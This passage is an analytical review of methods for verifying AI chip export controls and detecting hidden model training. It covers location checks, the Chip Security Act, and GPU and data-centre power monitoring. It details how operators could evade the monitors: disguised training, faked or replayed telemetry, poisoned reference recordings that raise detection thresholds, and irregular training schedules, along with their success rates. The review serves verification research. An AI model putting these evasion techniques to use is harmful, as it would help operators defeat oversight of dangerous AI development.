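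Inspectors need a reliable list of chips to check against. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls, has licence applications and export filings. These show how much a company has received over time but not what a site holds today. BIS already requires some foreign data centres with special export status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could extend this requirement to others.

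A serial number on a sticker is also weak evidence. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. Inspectors can get stronger evidence, though more slowly, by switching the chip on and authenticating it with the same kind of key that the delay test uses.

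Inspecting a site by video costs less than visiting it. The monitor can install fixed cameras, each in view of another so that any interference is recorded, or ask staff to carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them. The video could be artificially generated, however. An auditor can reduce this risk by making unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, but this protection will weaken if software can generate convincing responses in real time.

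Alternatively, BIS could select serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which would check and return them. The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country, but a day or two is long enough to fly them in from elsewhere. BIS could therefore also require owners to use an established shipping company whose records show where the parcel started. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

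In their ratings below, "novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls, although the necessary technology or legal framework exists.

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
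| Video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random returns | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The two "high" ratings for novel methods are forecasts, since nobody has tried either method against real smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald would layer the methods, using delay measurements as a continuous first check, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. This suits delay measurement, which is cheap but raises many false alarms, provided there are enough staff to follow them up.

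### How many chips to check

A monitor does not have to examine every chip. The formula for falsified records, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, also gives the chance that *k* checks find at least one missing chip, where *p* is now the share of registered chips that are missing. If 1% are missing, a monitor that wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs 0.99ᵏ to be no more than 0.05, which requires 299 checks.

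| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As with records, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock. If 10,000 of the million exported chips were missing, 299 checks would probably reveal the loss. The monitor would also need almost 300 checks to detect that a single company with 10,000 chips had secretly sold 100 of them. For the same assurance about each of 100 such companies, it would need nearly 30,000 checks.

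Avellar and Grunewald argue that returning randomly chosen chips would be a small burden because data centres already replace faulty ones. This is true when a few hundred requests are spread over a million chips. But a company with 10,000 chips would normally replace about 45 a year, and a request for 300 would multiply its work by more than six. Returns therefore suit sampling a small share of the chips across a whole region. An inspector who suspects one company should probably visit it instead.

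Faulty chips also cause false alarms. If owners did not report replacements to the register, about 0.9% of the listed chips would be missing for innocent reasons after two years, and a sample of 299 would include two or three of them on average. One missing chip would then prove little. The monitor would have to require disposal records, or take a larger sample and look for an unusually high number of missing chips. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict which serial numbers the inspector will choose or bring missing chips back in time for the inspection.

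### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making some of these checks compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version, according to the campaign group FDD Action (2026). Congressional leaders added the act to the annual defence bill in December 2026, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, would place new requirements on businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that day that the House could vote on the bill within the week.

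The act is less demanding than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out its terms as of June, when Huizenga proposed adding it to the House's defence bill; negotiators may have changed some details since. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The department could accept delay-based location, periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The June text also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a register of chips with their locations and users.

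Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, and nothing in the wording prevents the department from ordering surprise visits, but the objection is a good one because the sampling calculation fails if the operator knows about an audit in advance. Rehman also notes that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirements. A later change seems at least as important. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required the final rules to mandate a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was not in a forbidden country. Under the June version, the rules "may" include this requirement, but without it a monitor might never learn that a check had failed.

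The act does not apply to chips inside the United States, so an international agreement modeled on it would give other countries no way to check American clusters.

### Nvidia's software and the Chinese response

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location feature will estimate a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The software is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it. An outside monitor would have to obtain Nvidia's data and trust its servers.

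Whether Nvidia could make such checks compulsory is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could certainly do it. His account is not strong evidence by itself, because the representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster is one of the bill's sponsors. The prototype and Nvidia's own plans also suggest that the basic technique works, but it remains untested on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to falsify the results.

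In July 2026, the Chinese government denounced American chip restrictions as a threat to global supply chains, after lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It objects to the export controls as a whole, so better location software would not resolve that objection.

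### Security, privacy and cost

Any feature that lets a chip communicate with an outside server could give attackers a new way in, and a foreign buyer may worry that the manufacturer could use the feature to switch the chip off. Supporters can reply that the chip only has to sign a short message, through an interface with little access to the rest of the chip. Under the June text, the act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, changes to hardware, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. These limits will not reassure a buyer who distrusts the American government, because the buyer cannot tell from a statute what the firmware does. Independent experts would have to examine the code and confirm that the chips run that version.

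The register poses a greater privacy risk than the delay test. A 10 ms answer reveals only that a chip is somewhere in a circle 2,000 km across, and the message need not contain anything about the chip's work. But a list of every chip's location and user would be valuable to competitors, spies and military planners. The June text requires the department to consider how the rules could work in countries with strict data laws. A treaty might need a neutral body to hold the register, since few governments would want a rival to have it.

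Nobody has a good estimate of the full commercial cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts government spending at $12 million by 2031, enough for ten extra staff, mainly to write rules, process licences and prepare reports. Ten people could not inspect the world's data centres. Avellar and Grunewald would rely heavily on exporters and private auditors, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. The office also puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty to supply information on request. The figure leaves out the cost of installing location checks and any sales lost to foreign rivals, because the office puts new licence conditions in a different legal category. The June text would let the department waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department had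 met certain other conditions.

Supporters argue that verification could instead increase sales. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), suggested that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Cotton (2025) proposed a trial in Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that carried anti-smuggling software. Such a trial could measure how often honest owners fail the checks, which is needed to estimate the cost of verification.

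Knowing exactly where a chip is would not show who is using it, because a customer in a forbidden country can rent time on a chip that stays in an approved data centre. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for such remote access.

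## Laboratory recordings of what a single GPU is doing

Three laboratory studies in 2026 used physical readings, such as power draw, to try to tell whether individual GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) were training a model. All three recognised ordinary training almost every time, but their results with disguised training varied more. None of them used more than eight GPUs at once, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

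### Why training and inference draw power differently

Each step of training has three parts. In the forward pass, the GPU runs data through the network to produce an output. In the backward pass, it works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, as Wang, Singh and colleagues explain in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026). Finally, the optimiser update adjusts the weights. Memory speed limits this update more than arithmetic speed does, so the GPU's power usually dips briefly before the next step.

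Taking about ten readings a second, Wang and colleagues recorded this pattern in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They also found a larger drop whenever the software paused to save a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning is a reasonable stand-in for training from scratch because it repeats the same three parts, though on far fewer GPUs than a large run.

Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update. When a request arrives, the GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that prefill raises power to 80–90% of the chip's rated limit. The GPU then generates the answer one token at a time. This phase, called decode, draws only 40–60% of the limit because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory. A busy service handles many requests at different stages, so its power draw depends on the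 mix of prefill and decode.

Average power is a poor guide to what a GPU is doing, because prefill works the arithmetic units about as hard as training does. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. When a GPU is near its power limit, extra work also makes it run longer instead of drawing more power. Wang and colleagues found that inference power can rise and fall in a regular cycle, as training power does, if a fixed number of requests start together and finish at similar times. A monitor therefore needs to examine the detailed shape of the signal over time.

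Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the one clue an operator can never remove, since training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. The physics is sound, but a power sensor measures energy without showing how many tokens were processed, and training on a million tokens would use roughly the same energy as running inference on three million. The argument is much stronger if the monitor can check how much inference the operator performed.

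### Built-in readings and a sensor on the cable

Standard software can read the telemetry from Nvidia's GPUs at almost no cost, but the readings are coarse. Nvidia's documentation defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of a sample period (between a sixth of a second and one second) in which at least one program was running on the chip. A GPU could show 100% while doing very little arithmetic, so this measure differs from the utilisation in the formula for training compute.

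Power readings also have gaps. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 sampled power only 25% of the time. In four runs of the same short program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. New readings also arrive only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). These faults partly average out over hours of work, but they hide the rapid changes in power that best distinguish one kind of work from another.

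A more serious problem is that the operator's own software reads the values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work while the GPU trained a model. Better analysis would not help, because the data would be false. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and say that their method needs tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel that proves which GPU sent them, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Current GPUs provide little of this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether a monitor that trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it could use timing and memory measurements to estimate how busy a GPU is.

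Telemetry is more trustworthy when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer who rents GPUs controls the programs but not the underlying machine. An outside monitor relying on this telemetry would have to trust the cloud company.

A monitor can instead use its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop of coiled wire that fits around the GPU's supply cable. When the current changes, its magnetic field also changes and creates a small voltage in the coil. The coil needs no electrical contact with the GPU, and the operator's software cannot alter its output. Rogowski coils do not respond to steady current, and this one detects only changes faster than about 34 cycles a second. The slower rhythm of training is still visible because the rapid ripple in the current grows and shrinks as the GPU's work changes. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the strength of this ripple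 in two-millisecond slices.

A coil on the supply cable also misses the power a GPU draws through the slot that connects it to the computer, which can provide up to 75 watts. This is a small share for a chip that uses several hundred watts, but a complete installation would have to measure both the cable and the slot.

A monitor can observe the signal "without the operator's cooperation", as Gargiulo and Kulp put it, only after somebody has installed the coil. They acknowledge that the method requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. An operator would also have reason to object to a very fast sensor, because other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Readings taken once a second probably reveal much less.

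### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

Two of the studies used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories. In both, the classifier was a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree assigns a recording to a category through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the most common result becomes the forest's answer.

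Rahman and Tajdari built theirs on telemetry. They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference workloads, and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering (a table in the paper lists 16 others). The experiments covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. The software read nine signals once a second, and the researchers turned each 30-second window into 166 statistics, such as average power and how regularly the power pattern repeated.

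The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs outside its training data, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. When the researchers trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on undisguised work from a ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever type they left out. Training on several types mattered, because a classifier trained on a single type of consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

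The researchers then tried to evade their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise for training, tested them on the classifier and retrained it with the new examples. Before it had seen any examples of disguised training, the classifier missed some disguises completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen examples of. A real violator would not supply examples in advance, however, so the classifier could still miss a new disguise.

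A better guide is the test in which the researchers left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data and then tried to detect it. For families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, accuracy averaged 95.2%, but it was only 59% for the worst family. The classifier detected the two families that exploited such knowledge 87% and 43% of the time. When training was spread over several GPUs, it detected every disguise at least 99.6% of the time. This result is encouraging because large training runs always use many GPUs, but the machines in the test had at most eight.

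If the misses are random, a detection rate of 43% could still be enough to catch a run that lasts for weeks, since the monitor would get thousands of chances and permitted work triggers an alarm only 3% of the time. But if the classifier always misses a particular version of the disguise, watching for longer does not help. The 43% is an average over three versions, so it does not show which of these is closer to the truth. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitors have a structural advantage. Their results support this for disguises that resemble earlier ones, but offer much less support when the operator has studied the classifier.

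Gargiulo and Kulp made far more detailed recordings of a single GPU, an H200. They ran 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, recording each during inference and three types of training. They made ten recordings of each combination, or 680 in total. Another 250 recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sorting, ordinary matrix multiplication and idling. Each of the 930 recordings lasted five seconds, with about ten million readings a second.

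Their classifier first decided whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. The researchers tested it only on models whose recordings it had not seen, and it correctly identified training, inference or non-AI work 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The optimiser update was the most distinctive feature of training. Reducing the data to about 38,000 readings a second barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, because nearly all the useful information was in slow changes. A working monitor could therefore use much cheaper equipment, and a slower sensor might also expose fewer of the operator's secrets.

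The test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. Every recording of training contained at least one complete optimiser update, whereas a five-second window of a real run might fall between updates. The inference recordings contained only prefill-style work, so the classifier never had to recognise decoding, the process by which a chatbot generates its answers.

They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate, calculated across the 17 models. The middle column is for a classifier trained without any disguised recordings, and the last column is for one trained on the three disguises other than the one being tested.

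| Disguise | No disguises seen | Other three seen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra test for the brief dip during an optimiser update raised the last figure to at least 98%. But the researchers designed this test after studying how disguise D escaped detection, so the result does not show how well the system would detect a new disguise. They also set the test's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings they already had, but it did add some on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

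Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% in the examples Gargiulo and Kulp measured, and the slowest case needed more than three times as much chip time as ordinary training. Rahman and Tajdari think such costs would make large-scale evasion uneconomic. That seems right for a company competing on price, but a government that wanted a secret model might pay. Scher and Thiergart assume that such an operator could easily afford an extra 20%. The slowdown would still force the operator to use more chips or more time, which would give monitors a better chance of detecting the run by other methods.

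### Learning only what the operator has declared

Scher and Thiergart proposed an approach that does not need examples of forbidden work. Inspectors get temporary access to a data centre and record power or other readings while confirming from the code that it is running its usual permitted workloads. Later, without access to the code, the monitor compares new readings with these recordings and investigates any that don't match.

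Computer-security researchers face the same choice when they look for intruders in a network. A system that searches for known attacks is precise but misses new ones, while a system that learns normal behaviour can notice new attacks but raises more false alarms, according to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). Normal behaviour on an open network varies so much that it is hard to learn. An AI agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring operators to declare every workload, which would give monitors a reason to ask about anything undeclared. This requirement would also make training harder to hide, because the operator would have to imitate a particular permitted workload on that hardware rather than just look unlike training.

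Tom Kimpson, who also led the study of simulated power readings from data centres, tested the idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. This was apparently the first such test to use a sensor outside the chip. Kimpson again used one H200 with a Rogowski coil, this time taking about 200,000 readings a second, and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days, using a small language model with 168 million weights.

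The detector, called an isolation forest, learned only from recordings of decode, prefill and an idle GPU. It repeatedly splits the data at random values. A window of data that is unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of permitted work. An alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, and ended after five in a row did not.

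The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was three seconds. During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm.

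The detector succeeded by a narrow margin. Scores for the hardest disguised run went as low as 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from different samples of the same recordings, it came out as high as 0.641. Kimpson did not test any disguises designed to defeat this detector, or the type that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies.

A classifier trained on the same GPU did nearly as well in most tests and also caught all 188 episodes. The main advantage of training a monitor only on permitted work is therefore that its designers don't have to anticipate how an operator will cheat. Kimpson also tried two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One, trained on disguised examples, flagged all of the permitted prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the disguised runs. Differences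 in equipment probably contributed, since Kimpson could not fully reproduce the original accuracy even on the original data. Still, the result shows how badly a classifier can perform when the permitted work differs from its training examples.

A classifier's alarm suggests that a GPU is training a model, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the work does not resemble the declaration. Undeclared non-AI work kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that performed all the calculations of training but discarded the results. Even proof of training may not prove a violation, because an agreement could permit some kinds of training and forbid others. Baker and colleagues consider this sort of evidence too coarse to answer any of the monitor's main questions on its own.

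### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on which workloads were running during the reference recording. If inspectors accidentally leave out a permitted workload, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms when that workload runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor misses forbidden training but otherwise behaves normally.

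The difference can depend on a detail as small as which recordings the monitor uses. It uses one set to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set its threshold. Kimpson varied what each set contained.

| Work the model learned | Work that set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
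| Decode | Decode | Most began with an alarm already on | Almost constant alarm while idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | No alarms |

In the last case, the model had not been trained on idle GPUs, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those windows also helped set the threshold, so even without any cheating, the threshold rose above the scores of both idle windows and hidden training.

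An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by including training in the reference recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed. If about 5% of those windows show training, they get the highest scores and raise the threshold to their own level. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, the detection rate for the hardest disguised run fell from 100% to zero. The monitor would also have seemed to improve, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms.

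Training can also contaminate the recordings the model learns from, so that the model treats training as normal work and gives it a low score. When 7% of the windows in those recordings showed training, the monitor no longer flagged any windows from an ordinary fine-tuning run.

One safeguard is to run known training and check that the monitor flags it. The silent monitor in the table flagged only 0.17% of training windows, compared with 100% for the working one, so this test would have revealed the failure immediately. It would not have revealed the contaminated threshold, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that closely resembles permitted work, so the monitor does need some examples of disguise, though only for checking.

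Inspectors would also have to make sure that no training takes place while they record. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may find it hard to know whether the code they are shown is the code that is running. A single visit would not be enough. A reference that Kimpson built from a few minutes of decoding on one day flagged 29% of the decoding windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run.

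### From one GPU to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be a minor nuisance on a single GPU, but if the same rate held across 100,000 GPUs, there would be about 11,000 false alarms an hour, far more than any inspectorate could investigate one by one. The telemetry classifier would do worse if a monitor acted on every window it flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 3.1% and 120 windows an hour per GPU, it would produce about 370,000 flags an hour on 100,000 GPUs running only permitted work.

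The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain because it comes from one event. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, one false alarm in 8.8 hours gives a 95% interval of about 0.003 to 0.63 an hour for the true rate, or about 290 to 63,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs.

Even this range is probably too optimistic for a busy data centre. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm occurred while it was idle. Kimpson monitored declared inference for less than half an hour on the test day. There were no false alarms in that time, but a test this short cannot rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour per GPU, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs. The inference was all decoding, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate for prefill.

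A convincing test would have to be much larger. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 GPUs would produce no more than one false alarm an hour in total, researchers would need about 300,000 GPU-hours of permitted work without a single alarm. That would take 34 years on one GPU or less than two weeks on 1,000. The computer-security literature gives little reason to expect such a low rate without special effort. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for detecting intruders still raised false alarms on about one innocent event in a hundred, more than twenty years after a well-known paper had warned that this was too many.

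Combining alarms from many GPUs could help, because a large training run would affect many of them at the same time. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 11,000 an hour would put about 30 of the 100,000 GPUs in false alarm at any moment. If these alarms were independent, the number would almost never reach 100 by chance, so the monitor could respond only when at least 100 GPUs were in alarm together. Hidden training on 1,000 GPUs would easily exceed that threshold, even if the monitor detected it on only 43% of them. Ignoring smaller runs would matter little, because a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hundred would need about eight years.

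However, false alarms in a real data centre would be correlated. A software update or a newly released model could change the power pattern of thousands of GPUs at once, which would look much like the start of a hidden training run. The monitor would then have fewer alarms to investigate, but each would involve a large part of the data centre. The operator could explain many of them by declaring the change, but inspectors would then have to make new reference recordings and guard against contamination again. Nobody has measured how often such false alarms would occur.

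Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require one sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. At Kimpson's sampling rate, 100,000 coils would produce about 40 gigabytes of data a second, so the equipment would probably have to analyse the signal locally. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would have larger errors. Kimpson did not test a coil on several GPUs at once, and hidden training on one of them might be much harder to recognise in their combined current.

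## What power measurements can say about a whole data centre

One meter on a data centre's supply would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip, and it may also record a clearer signal for large training runs. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100 at full load by only about 0.4%, because a chip working alone never has to wait for others. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all wait at the same moments, so the whole building's power draw falls during each wait and rises again afterwards.

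### The rhythm of synchronous training

In synchronous training, no chip can start the next round of calculation, or iteration, until all of them have exchanged their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to idle power during the exchange. The combined swing in power grows in proportion to the number of chips and can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre.

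The iteration cadence is the rate at which this cycle repeats, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency, and a regular cycle appears in it as a narrow line. If each iteration takes one second, the line is at 1 Hz. In the production data that Choukse and colleagues describe, cycles lasted from less than a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

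A data centre's power draw varies during a training run because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

Inference has no comparable rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing and the power fluctuations spread over many frequencies. Demand can still surge when millions of users start their working day, as *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out, but such a surge does not repeat every second.

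Measurements from a real site support this account of training. The American utility Dominion Energy has more than a year of grid-side recordings of a 100 MW AI training load. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, show two months of them, with lines at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz that vanished on 22 July. The second line is at twice the frequency of the first, as one would expect from a cycle with abrupt rises and falls. Engineers had at first mistaken the 0.4 Hz rhythm for a stability problem on the grid, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

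A utility can make recordings like Dominion's without entering the data centre, so a monitor with the utility's help might not need the operator's cooperation. The recordings also show that a data centre's power equipment does not always smooth out the rhythm. But Dominion already knew that the site was training models, and a monitor would have to infer that from the signal.

### Following a wandering line

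In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to find the line automatically. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one, using a model of training power that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). One large training run accounted for 90% of the simulated workload's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest, so the detector had to find one strong line among several weak ones. For comparison, the researchers replaced the large run with inference and kept the eight small jobs.

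The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The detector then gives each cell a contrast:

Contrast = ln (strength at this frequency ÷ median strength in this frame)

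Here ln is the natural logarithm. A cell at the median has a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 3. Because the comparison is within a single frame, a general rise in power use does not produce a line.

Next, the detector looks for the best path through the grid, choosing one frequency in each frame:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, Lⱼ is the contrast of the chosen cell in frame j, and kⱼ is that cell's position on the frequency scale. The detector adds up the contrasts along a path, subtracts a penalty λ of 1 for each step of one-sixteenth of a hertz in frequency, and divides by N. The score V is the highest result of any path.

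The penalty lets the path follow a slowly moving line but lowers the score of a path that jumps between unrelated bright spots. Suppose a line with a contrast of 3 moves up by one step, leaving a contrast of 0 behind. Following it adds 3 to the score and subtracts 1 for the move, while staying put adds 0, so the path should move. Noise also produces strong cells, but they are scattered, and a path that joined them would lose most of its score to penalties. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, by keeping only the best route to each cell as it moves from frame to frame. Researchers use it in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

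The monitor raises an alarm when V exceeds about 0.91, a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A path without jumps would reach this threshold only if its cells were typically 2.5 times as strong as the median. The best path in one example of inference scored 0.73.

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected all of those whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at a fixed frequency, detected 98% of runs when the cadence did not drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Monitors therefore need to track the cadence as it drifts if real cadences vary as much as the simulated ones.

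The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Each result came from 200 recordings with the large training run and 200 without it. The researchers set the threshold so that at most two of the 200 recordings without the run would exceed it. With so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, even if the simulation were perfect.

### What the meter has to record

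Many meters report an average over a short window, and a window of the wrong length can erase the rhythm. The fraction of a cycle's swing that survives averaging is:

Surviving fraction = | sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ) |

where f is the cycle's frequency in hertz and τ is the length of the window in seconds. For a 1 Hz rhythm and a one-second window, the top of the fraction is sin(π), which is zero. The window always covers exactly one cycle, so the high and low parts cancel wherever it starts. With a half-second window, the fraction is 1 ÷ (π/2), or 0.64, so 64% of the swing survives.

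The simulations showed the same effect. The tracker detected 94% of runs with half-second averaging but only 32% with one-second averaging. It also needed at least two readings a second, and it detected only 33% of runs with one. Meters that filter out rapid changes before each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

These requirements are modest, but ordinary electricity accounts would not meet them. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Dominion's instruments take 30 readings a second, which is more than enough. The limit on averaging also depends on the cadence. At Dominion's training site, where the cadence is 0.4 Hz, averaging over one second would preserve 76% of the swing.

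### What hiding the rhythm costs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight strategies for hiding a training run from the meter, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the tracker worked. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 versions they tried. Only an extremely irregular training schedule defeated it in most five-minute windows. One form of this strategy hid training in 55% of windows and another in 73%, without slowing the chips.

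However, an irregular schedule makes the training itself less efficient. The researchers measured this by training a language model with 30 million weights. The form that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more compute to reach the same error as ordinary training, while the form that hid 73% needed 93% more. After the researchers tuned the settings for both ordinary and irregular training, the 93% figure fell to 81%. The range of 93–267% that the paper emphasises therefore overstates the extra compute a well-informed operator would need for evasion, because the form that hides training best also needs less compute.

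An 81% overhead would still slow training considerably. At 40% utilisation, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 121 days to train instead of 67 on the same chips. But Llama has more than 13,000 times as many weights as the test model, and nobody has measured the overhead at anything near that size.

### From five minutes to a day

As with the single-GPU classifiers, watching for longer helps only if the misses are random. If the tracker had an independent 27% chance of detecting training in each five-minute window, it would flag about 78 windows a day during a hidden run, compared with about three at a facility without one, so monitors would soon detect any hidden run.

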